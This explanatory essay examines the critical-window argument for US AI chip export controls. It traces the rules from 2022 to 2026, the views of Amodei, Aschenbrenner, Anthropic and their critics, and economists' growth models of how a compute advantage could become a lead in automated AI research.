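# The critical-window argument for AI chip export controls

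## What do US chip controls restrict, and what is an intelligence explosion?

The critical-window argument supports US export controls on the chips that run artificial intelligence. Its supporters say the controls need to keep China short of computing power only during the few years when AI research becomes automated, even if China responds by building its own chip industry. Critics say the controls make China race harder and make war over Taiwan more likely. The rules have changed almost every year since 2022, and AI research has not yet been fully automated.

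### AI chips and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and training or running one is almost entirely a matter of multiplying those weights by other numbers. Ordinary processors are good at long, varied sequences of instructions but poor at bulk arithmetic. The best-known AI chips grew out of graphics processors (GPUs), because drawing a video game takes the same kind of arithmetic. A leading model always needs more than one chip, so companies wire thousands of them together. Performance then depends on how fast each chip does arithmetic, how fast it reads its memory, and how fast the links between chips carry data. US regulators have set limits on all three at different times.

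Compute is the computing power available to train AI models, run experiments and operate the finished models. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for months. Before such a run, researchers carry out many smaller ones to learn which changes in design or data are worth making. The finished model also uses compute whenever it answers a user or works on a task by itself. All of this draws on the same stock of chips, so a company with too few has to settle for a smaller model, fewer experiments or fewer customers.

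American companies design most of the world's AI chips. *Beyond Chips*, an American Action Forum think-tank paper that uses figures from Stanford's AI Index, reports that at the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for 67 percent of global AI compute capacity, Google for 18 percent and Amazon for 11 percent. China's Huawei had a small but growing share. All three American companies send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan.

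TSMC in turn depends on other companies' machines. The most demanding are for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate the rest of the equipment market. The American Action Forum estimates that the United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 percent of the value added in chip-making equipment.

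The US government has unusual leverage because there are so few suppliers, nearly all of them in the United States or friendly countries. It can use chip controls to block sales of finished chips to China and to stop data centres elsewhere from renting chips to Chinese firms. It can also use tool controls to block sales of the machines that make chips.

### The controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and runs the controls. It usually requires exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning exports outright, and it announces in advance how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve or refuse. The rules also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so the bureau can control the sale of a chip made in Taiwan.

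The first controls of this kind came on 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out their terms. Exporters needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or parts for a supercomputer. They also needed one to send equipment to any Chinese factory that made processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, working memory with an 18-nanometre half-pitch or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for factories owned by multinational companies were reviewed case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help run such plants. Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in somebody else's data centre.

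The bureau justified these controls by citing weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) relates a different explanation from Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*. He says the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, and it wanted to slow China's progress.

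A year later the bureau revised both halves. The 2022 test for chips had combined computing power with the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia had responded by making versions for China with slower links but most of the computing power. The October 2023 update tested only computing power, to catch a wider range of chips, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement beyond China to other countries that US law treats as security concerns, though it presumed approval for most of them. More important for later events, a company with its headquarters or parent in China now needed a licence for AI chips wherever in the world it wanted them. Exporters evidently lost sight of this, because the bureau issued guidance in May 2026 reminding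 them that the requirement had applied since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

A companion rule updated the tool controls, and the United States worked with the Netherlands and Japan to place similar limits on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. Companies had complained about the lack of warning in 2022. The bureau replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire the tools they needed and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

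In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the most ambitious of these rules and the only one that was never enforced. The AI diffusion rule would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and would have placed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Friendly countries and companies that accepted security conditions would have kept their access, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, because it said the rule stifled American innovation and hurt relations with other countries, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*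 reports. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, although people often call the May announcement a repeal.

The next change loosened the chip controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though well short of the company's best. Jake Sullivan, who had been Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". The bureau turned the announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are fairly elaborate:

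- The chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and its memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and the exports may not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them.
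- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
- The Chinese customer must screen its own users, and the exporter must give the bureau a list of remote users in China and seven other places, Russia and Iran among them.

The government also takes 25 percent of the sale price. Brookings reported that no H200s had gone to China under the policy by late February because American security reviews and Chinese import rules were both still pending. As a side effect of the regulation, a Chinese company might now get a licence to install H200s in China but would still face a presumption of denial for a data centre in Malaysia.

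Renting avoided that problem because the chips could belong to someone else. The bureau closed most of this route in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public comments on it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" in these documents to mean AI of every kind.) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will review applications case by case. Online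 shops and social media companies may still rent compute for their recommendation systems.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. About 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 points each would reach that figure, so the rule exempts small customers but not anyone who wants to train a leading model. Data centres that already served Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

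The same rule makes three other changes. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies with sites in those countries are exempt if they report their shipments. Foreign foundries now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a Chinese designer is not a restricted AI chip. The rule also finally removes the diffusion rule from the regulations.

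Within days, on 23 November, the bureau also filed a rule adding Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. Supplying them with anything that US export rules cover now requires a licence, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the bureau cited a "significant risk" that the seven would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not assert that any of them had done so. Megaspeed was already under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, according to Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026).

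### What automated AI research would look like

The official reasons for these rules are mostly military. The critical-window argument depends on a different use of compute, which is AI research itself.

A hypothetical AI company has a thousand researchers and a hundred thousand chips. A researcher with an idea for a better way to train models writes the code with some help from AI, waits for a turn on a few hundred chips, studies the result and decides what to try next. Then the company's models take over all of these steps. Fifty thousand copies of its best model work day and night. Some propose changes, others write the code and run the tests, and others look for mistakes. The best findings go into the next big training run, and the resulting model takes over the research. People still own the company and pay for the electricity, but none of the research steps require them. The fifty thousand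 copies and their experiments share the same hundred thousand chips.

In full recursive self-improvement, AI models build their successors without human work. Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, since AI companies have for years used their models for ordinary jobs such as writing code. It judges that the full version is not yet possible but may be getting close.

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, here the automation of AI research. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows once AI does most of that research. The two are separate, so a person can expect automation next year followed by a slow takeoff, or automation in 2045 followed by an abrupt one.

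An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase in 1965 for what would happen once a machine could design better machines than people can. Simple arithmetic shows why the idea is plausible and where it can fail. If building one generation of models takes twelve months, and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the later ones take six months, then three, then one and a half, and the total never exceeds two years, however many generations there are. More generally, if each generation takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, the total for an endless series is the first interval divided by 1 − *r*, which is finite whenever *r* is below 1. In practice, a shortage of chips or power, or some physical limit, would end the series early. Improvements may also get harder to find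 as the easy ones run out. If the added difficulty exactly cancels the added speed, *r* equals 1, every generation takes twelve months, and there is no explosion.

The dispute over the controls is largely about which of these pictures is right, and Rhodium Group sees two camps in it. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and many technology policy hawks believe that the United States has a limited window in which to use its advantage in compute, and that any delay in tightening the controls could hand that advantage to China. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, and other prominent technology figures see recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. They argue that China could stay dependent on American chips, and that tighter controls would only speed up its move to its own.

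## What does the critical-window argument claim?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the best-known version of the argument, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released models that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and had apparently cost far less to train. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent. Amodei argued that the controls now mattered even more, even though there seemed little point in withholding chips if good AI no longer took many of them.

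### Amodei's case for a window

He argued that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing, and he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. By that estimate, DeepSeek's low costs were unremarkable, since its model roughly matched American ones that were seven to ten months older. DeepSeek also had plenty of hardware, reportedly 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, worth about $1 billion.

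Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips by then. If China had them too, both countries would have powerful AI, and he feared that China would gain an advantage because it could put more talent and money into military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He raised the possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help build smarter AI.

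He was not very worried about smuggling at that scale, because traders can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would find it much harder to hide ten billion or a hundred billion. He said his aim was to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

He was blunter about timing the following month, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. Jordan Schneider, the host, raised Nvidia's objection that every chip America refuses to sell creates demand for Huawei's. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but called a span that long "almost irrelevant". He said the period that mattered, the critical window, would come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and that policy should focus on it.

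A year later he gave nearly the same dates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that the critical period would very likely fall within the next several years, and that China was several years behind in making leading chips in quantity. He conceded in a footnote that the controls can gain a few years at most, because China will eventually build its own chips.

### Why a short lead might be worth so much

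Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier, more dramatic case in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that automated researchers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of two or three years would then amount to a gap of 20 to 30 years in weapons. He estimated that the American-led coalition had about that much of an advantage over Iraq in 1991, when it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thought a lead of a few months could be decisive if takeoff were fast enough. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, similarly compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War.

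The Gulf War comparison holds only if armies can build new weapons and learn to use them about as fast as AI can design them. The 1991 coalition had spent decades buying its equipment and training people to use it. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown frictions could slow this process, though he expects robot factories to produce enormous numbers of weapons.

Aschenbrenner agreed with Amodei about the value of a short lead, but he trusted chip controls much less to protect it. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough, and he estimated that Huawei's were only two to three times worse value for money than Nvidia's. He expected electricity to limit the biggest data centres before chips did, and China adds power capacity far faster than America. He thought America's main advantage was its training methods, which might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even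 100 times bigger. But he warned that China could steal those methods, or the finished weights, unless the AI companies greatly improved their security.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

In May 2026 Anthropic published the argument as a policy paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In one scenario, Washington tightens the controls and stops distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a big advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

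In the other scenario, the gaps in the rules stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys its slightly weaker models faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap data centres to the rest of the world. Anthropic presents both futures as hypothetical. It hopes the United States can "lock in" the longer lead by acting now, but gives no calculation to show how the policies would produce a lead of 12 or 24 months.

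The paper also objects to the word "race", because there is no finish line after which one side has won. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage. That is slightly at odds with the idea of a window that is about to close, but compounding connects the two. More compute allows more experiments, which yield better methods, and better models then do more of the research. On this account, China would find it harder to catch up each year, though it would not be shut out on any particular day.

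Anthropic, which sells AI models and gains from limits on its rivals, lobbies for those limits. In December 2025, its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Chhabra had helped create the 2022 controls, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

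Anthropic's interests conflict, though. Nvidia, a major investor in the company, wants to sell chips to China, as Semafor noted when Amodei called the plan to allow such sales "crazy" in January 2026. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group with no models to sell, takes much the same view of the controls in *Why America Wins*, a companion to its scenario *AI 2027*. The group would prefer that the United States and China stop racing and agree on a framework for developing AI, so commercial interest cannot fully explain support for the controls.

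### The premises

Supporters seldom set the argument out step by step. Pieced together from their writings, it has six premises:

1. The controls bind in time, so that Chinese firms are short of compute when AI models take over AI research.
2. That takeover comes before substitution closes the compute gap. Substitution is China's replacement of American chips and foreign tools with its own. The compute gap is US compute divided by the compute available to Chinese firms, for instance 6 to 1.
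3. An advantage in compute converts into a lead, meaning the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present AI capability.
4. The lead does not leak away through theft, smuggling, rented chips or distillation.
5. The United States and its allies can put the lead to good use.
6. Provoking China does less harm than the lead does good.

If the premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, they would all hold about 26 percent of the time. That figure is too low, because most of the premises can be partly true. For example, leaks could halve a lead without eliminating it. But the calculation helps explain how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

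A country's total compute is an imperfect guide to how far ahead it is in AI. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. Yet in its scenario China is only three to six months behind. American chips are spread among many competing companies, while in the scenario China gathers 10 percent of the world's compute into a single national project. The largest American project has 15 to 20 percent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as its Chinese rival.

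Leakage can shorten the American lead even if the compute gap stays wide. Anthropic says American models are only "several months" ahead today, and that Chinese companies have stayed that close through talent, smuggled chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and distillation. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule blocked most of these rentals but doesn't address the theft of model weights. If China stole a model's weights, it would avoid the whole cost of training but would still need chips to run many copies.

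Supporters want to use part of the lead to work on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, America might use six months to make sure its own systems were safe. Aschenbrenner also wanted to "cash in" part of a two-year lead, and thought a two-month lead would leave no margin. This use competes with the military one because each month spent on caution shortens the lead.

Proponents say less about provocation. Anthropic's paper treats an overwhelming American advantage as a deterrent to aggression. Aschenbrenner was more worried and expected strong incentives to strike first, at least in the early stages. He noted that forecasts for powerful AI and for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had both converged on about 2027.

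### The timing condition

The premises about dates are easier to check in symbols. Let *b* be the date the controls bind, *a* the date AI models take over AI research, *w* the length of the critical window in years, and *s* the date substitution closes the compute gap. The argument needs

*b* ≤ *a* and *a* + *w* ≤ *s*.

In words, the controls must bind before the window opens, and the window must close before China can supply itself.

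The dates in this table are illustrative and are nobody's forecast. In each row the controls bind before *a*.

| Case | *a* | *w* | Window closes (*a* + *w*) | *s* | Years to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early automation | 2028 | 2 | 2030 | 2033 | 3 |
| Late automation | 2036 | 2 | 2038 | 2033 | −5 |
| Early automation, faster substitution | 2028 | 2 | 2030 | 2031 | 1 |

If *w* is 2 and *s* is 2033, automation in 2028 meets the condition, because the window closes in 2030, three years before China has enough chips of its own. Automation in 2036 fails it, because China has enough chips three years before the window opens. The latest automation date that meets the condition is 2031.

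The same arithmetic shows why supporters can agree with critics that the controls speed up substitution and still want them. Suppose that China's chip industry would have caught up in 2036 if America had kept selling, and that the controls bring this forward to 2033. If automation comes in 2028, the three years of lead that America loses all fall after the window has closed, when the lead has already served its purpose. In that case, faster substitution would do damage only if China caught up before 2030. If automation comes in 2036, the lost years fall before the window instead. America would then enter the decisive period having given up both its sales and its hold over China's supply, and it would face a rival with a mature chip industry.

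The condition sets a latest date for the controls but no earliest one. A government that knew *a* could keep allowing chip sales to China until shortly before it. But nobody knows *a*, and chips already sold keep working for years. A ban signed today also may not affect Chinese models for a year or two, because a company needs months to install new chips and months more to train a model on them. Tool controls take even longer to have an effect, because factories keep the machines they already have.

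The AI Futures Project makes almost the same argument. Its crucial period is 2027 to 2028. It thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America enforces the controls as poorly as it has so far, or in the late 2030s if enforcement is strict and extends to key equipment and components. It also accepts that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion comes only in the 2030s. Amodei's dates allow a larger margin for error. His window opens by 2030 at the latest, and 10 to 15 years from his 2025 interview is 2035 to 2040.

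Barath Harithas is more cautious about relying on any such dates. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he agrees that the controls are really about being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. But he warns policymakers against celebrating, because AGI's date is uncertain, China is preparing for a long containment, and the contest may have barely begun.

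*w* is the hardest quantity to determine. If the competition has no finish line, as Anthropic maintains, then the window has no obvious end and no value of *s* is late enough. But a compounding lead might sustain itself even after China has its own chips, in which case *w* covers only the years needed to establish that lead. Anthropic also sees little evidence that China's chip industry will challenge American and allied leadership, so *s* may be very distant. However, the dates are not independent. Anthropic expects advanced AI to speed up semiconductor research, so a Chinese company with good enough models could make *s* earlier, while American companies used theirs to move the frontier further ahead.

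### Other reasons for the controls

Many people support chip controls for reasons unrelated to automated research, most commonly military ones. Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls under Biden, said AI could improve command and control, targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare, according to The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025).

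The military case for the controls doesn't depend on a critical window, because keeping chips from the Chinese armed forces could matter as much in 2040 as in 2027. For that purpose, it is a serious drawback if the controls lead China to replace foreign chips with its own sooner, because they no longer keep chips from the armed forces once China can make them itself. A targeting system can also run on far fewer chips than it takes to train a leading model, and smugglers can supply small numbers.

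Amodei gives another reason for the controls that does not depend on early automation. In another footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that he would refuse to sell chips to China even if powerful AI were much further off. He argues that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America does, so selling it chips only helps it in the meantime. If he is right, the controls barely change *s*, and the main drawback critics see in them mostly disappears. Evidence about timelines can't settle whether he is right, because his claim is about Chinese policy.

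### Farrell's reading of US policy

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, read the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 as a bet on AGI in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He identified five bets behind the rule: that more compute would keep producing better AI, that AGI was close, that export controls could keep chips from China, that the Bureau of Industry and Security had the staff and information to run such a scheme, and that the incoming administration would go along with it.

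The critical-window argument is a bet on AGI. If AI is about to start improving itself, a lead over the next couple of years could become a long-term advantage; otherwise, the lead will matter less and fade sooner. Farrell thought such assumptions probably explained American officials' urgency. According to Defense One (2025), a senior White House official told reporters that the United States was "in a critical window right now", with its models six to 18 months ahead of China's. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, spoke of a "critical time window", according to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*.

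The reading fits 2025 better than 2022. In *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (2023), Farrell himself, writing with Abraham Newman, described the original controls as a countermeasure to China's military ambitions. ChatGPT was released a month after the first controls, and Transformer reports that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after its release. In Chris Miller's account of 2022, AI was central from the beginning, but officials could want to slow China's AI without betting that AGI would arrive by a particular date.

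Farrell would not have taken the bet, because he was "very confident" that no such transformation was near. He cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that AI company leaders have a commercial interest in their predictions and a poor forecasting record. Similarly, Brookings argued in February 2026 that AI scaling seemed to have stalled and that strict controls therefore made less sense. In April, however, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Finding bugs is far from automating AI research, but this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaling had stalled.

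Farrell also acknowledged that he might be wrong. If a great technological transformation really was close, he wrote, the United States would only have to get enough right to stay ahead for just long enough. American policy since then has not followed any single bet. In January 2026 the government opened the way for H200 sales to China, which is hard to justify if the window is about to open. In November it restricted the renting of chips abroad, which is much easier to justify on that assumption.

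## How would more compute become a lead in automated AI research?

Anthropic did not show how an advantage in chips would turn into months of lead, but economists' models of research can help show this. Economists have mostly used these models to study whether AI progress would speed up by itself, though the same equations can describe two rivals with unequal amounts of compute.

### What the chips would do

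A company that wants to do more AI research now has to hire people as well as buy chips. Once AI models can do the research, it will need only the chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run, based on the number of tokens, or word fragments, that its models can process. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a working day of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level models will need about as much compute to run as today's. A rival with a sixth of the compute could run just over three million.

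These researchers would also need chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the final training of its models took the rest. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. Better software lets a company do more with all of these chips. If a new model does the same work with half the compute, the company can run twice as many copies.

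Extra compute adds much less to research output while people still do an essential part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and a shortage of work on any task holds back the rest. Suppose two rivals have equally large human staffs. The leader has enough compute for its models to do 60 times as much work as its staff, and the follower has enough for 10 times. At the paper's main setting for how easily one task can replace another, its formula gives the leader only about 24 percent more research output than the follower if AI can do half of the tasks, but more than four times as much if AI can do 90 percent of them.

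The best reason to believe in a critical window is that the same sixfold advantage in chips matters little before the automation of AI research begins and a great deal when it is nearly complete. The figures of 60 and 10 used to illustrate this are invented.

### A simple growth law

In the standard model that Chan and colleagues use, research effort drives progress, and progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out. With fully automated research, effort is the amount of compute multiplied by how well the software uses it. The model then becomes

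dA/dt = C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

with the units chosen so that no other constant is necessary. The symbols mean:

- *A* is the software level. Doubling it lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers.
- *t* is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *C* is compute.
- λ (lambda) measures the returns to parallel effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers working at once make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
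- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

If compute stays constant, the equation rearranges to dA / A^(1+λ−β) = C^λ dt. Integrating both sides from the starting level gives a function of *A* alone on the left and C^λ·t on the right. Two rivals that start with the same software therefore reach any given level at the same value of C^λ·t. If one has 1/k as much compute, its C^λ is smaller by a factor of k^λ, so it takes k^λ times as long.

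Suppose λ is 0.5 and the leader needs 12 months to reach some important level. With a compute gap of 6 to 1, the follower needs 12 × √6, or about 29 months, and reaches it about 17 months after the leader. Doubling the gap to 12 to 1 increases the follower's time to about 42 months and the leader's lead to about 30 months.

The answer is very sensitive to λ. The table gives the follower's time in months when the leader takes 12.

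| λ | 2 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 | 19 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 29 | 42 |
| 1 | 24 | 72 | 144 |
| 1.4 | 32 | 147 | 389 |

The 2-to-1 column is close to the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the biggest American project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's. With λ at 0.5, that would put the follower three to five months behind after a year. America could benefit fully from its national stock of chips only if its companies pooled them or shared what they learned.

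Assuming constant compute also overstates the lead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both rivals' stocks grew that fast and the gap stayed at 6 to 1, the follower would need about 22 months instead of 29, because it would do much of its research with chips it didn't have at the start. The lead would fall from 17 months to 10.

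### Explosive and slowing growth

The percentage growth rate of *A* is C^λ · A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress is explosive. If λ is less than β, the software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls. The follower takes k^λ times as long in either case, because β does not appear in that factor.

The difference is in how far apart the rivals are on a given date. In the next table, both rivals start at a software level of 1, the leader has six times as much compute, λ is 0.5, and the leader reaches level 16 after 12 months. β is 0.25 in the explosive case and 0.75 in the slowing one.

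| Month | Explosive: leader | Explosive: follower | Slowing: leader | Slowing: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 2.5 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 18 | 256 | 4.3 | 39 | 6.8 |
| 23 | about 330,000 | 7.3 | 72 | 10 |

In both cases the follower reaches level 16 in month 29. In the explosive case, the leader's software level heads toward infinity in month 24, five months earlier. In practice the curve would flatten before then, but the follower might still face a rival that had already made most of the gains possible from software. In the slowing case, the leader's software is only about seven times better than the follower's in month 23, and the ratio would never exceed 36.

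The length of a lead in months is therefore a poor measure of power by itself, because a seventeen-month lead could mean either a somewhat better product or a completely different class of machine.

Faster growth can shorten the lead while making it more valuable. With λ at 0.5 and a gap of 6 to 1, the lead grows by about 1.45 months for every month of automated research. A leader that reached the important level in four months would be less than six months ahead at that point. At that rate, the lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's hopeful scenario would take roughly 8 to 17 months of fully automated research from an equal start.

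### What is known about λ and β

Researchers have tried harder to estimate the ratio λ/β, usually called *r*, than to estimate λ. Growth is explosive when *r* is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Tadepalli lists other estimates, the lowest being 0.83, for computer chess.

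The lead in months depends only on λ, and the evidence for its value is weak. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. By the table above, a λ of 1.40 would put a follower with a sixth of the compute more than eleven years behind after one year. It would also mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which is hard to believe because researchers often repeat each other's work. Tadepalli assumes that λ cannot exceed 1 and points out that the historical data can't be used to estimate λ separately from the other parameters. The data also come from years when training runs were growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from more chips. The λ of 0.5 in the worked example is a reasonable guess rather than a measured value.

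Tadepalli's own estimates separate efficiency from capability, which the simple law combines. Efficiency is how much work AI models get from each chip on tasks they can already do. It has risen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, so the returns are 1.07. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and its returns are 3.45. Both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion on fixed compute, and both did in 49 percent of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

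The feedback does not seem to be self-sustaining yet. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would be if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since it launched its coding agent in February 2025, so the gain was about 9 percent per point, compounded. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, which makes the shortfall larger, but the gain per point has been increasing.

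There may also be no constant λ. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can usefully work at once. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, one round after another. AI research has the same problem, since some experiments must wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers need to avoid all having the same idea.

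If this ceiling is low enough, it could wipe out the leader's advantage. Suppose only a million AI researchers could work together productively. A leader with 20 million and a follower with three million would then make progress at the same speed, apart from whatever the leader gained by using its spare chips for larger experiments. Trammell expects better tools for coordinating AI models to raise the ceiling, and AI researchers should be easier to organise than people because they can share code and memories directly. But raising the ceiling takes research, and the side that does it first might keep its method secret.

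### Do experiments limit progress?

If a company had 20 million AI researchers but too few chips for their experiments, the researchers would wait a long time to run them. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, counts this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Under one formula that economists often use for inputs that cannot fully replace each other, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, according to the same note.

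That would still be very fast, but the true limit could be much lower. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Researchers replace compute easily in one of their models, but hardly at all in the other, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips would be impossible in that second model. Chan and colleagues explain that better software would not solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

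The dispute is partly about whether small experiments are good enough, and the evidence so far does not settle this. Human researchers already use tests on very small models to predict how some designs will perform at large scale, and automated researchers might get better at this. They might also look for improvements that need no experiments. But a trick that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one.

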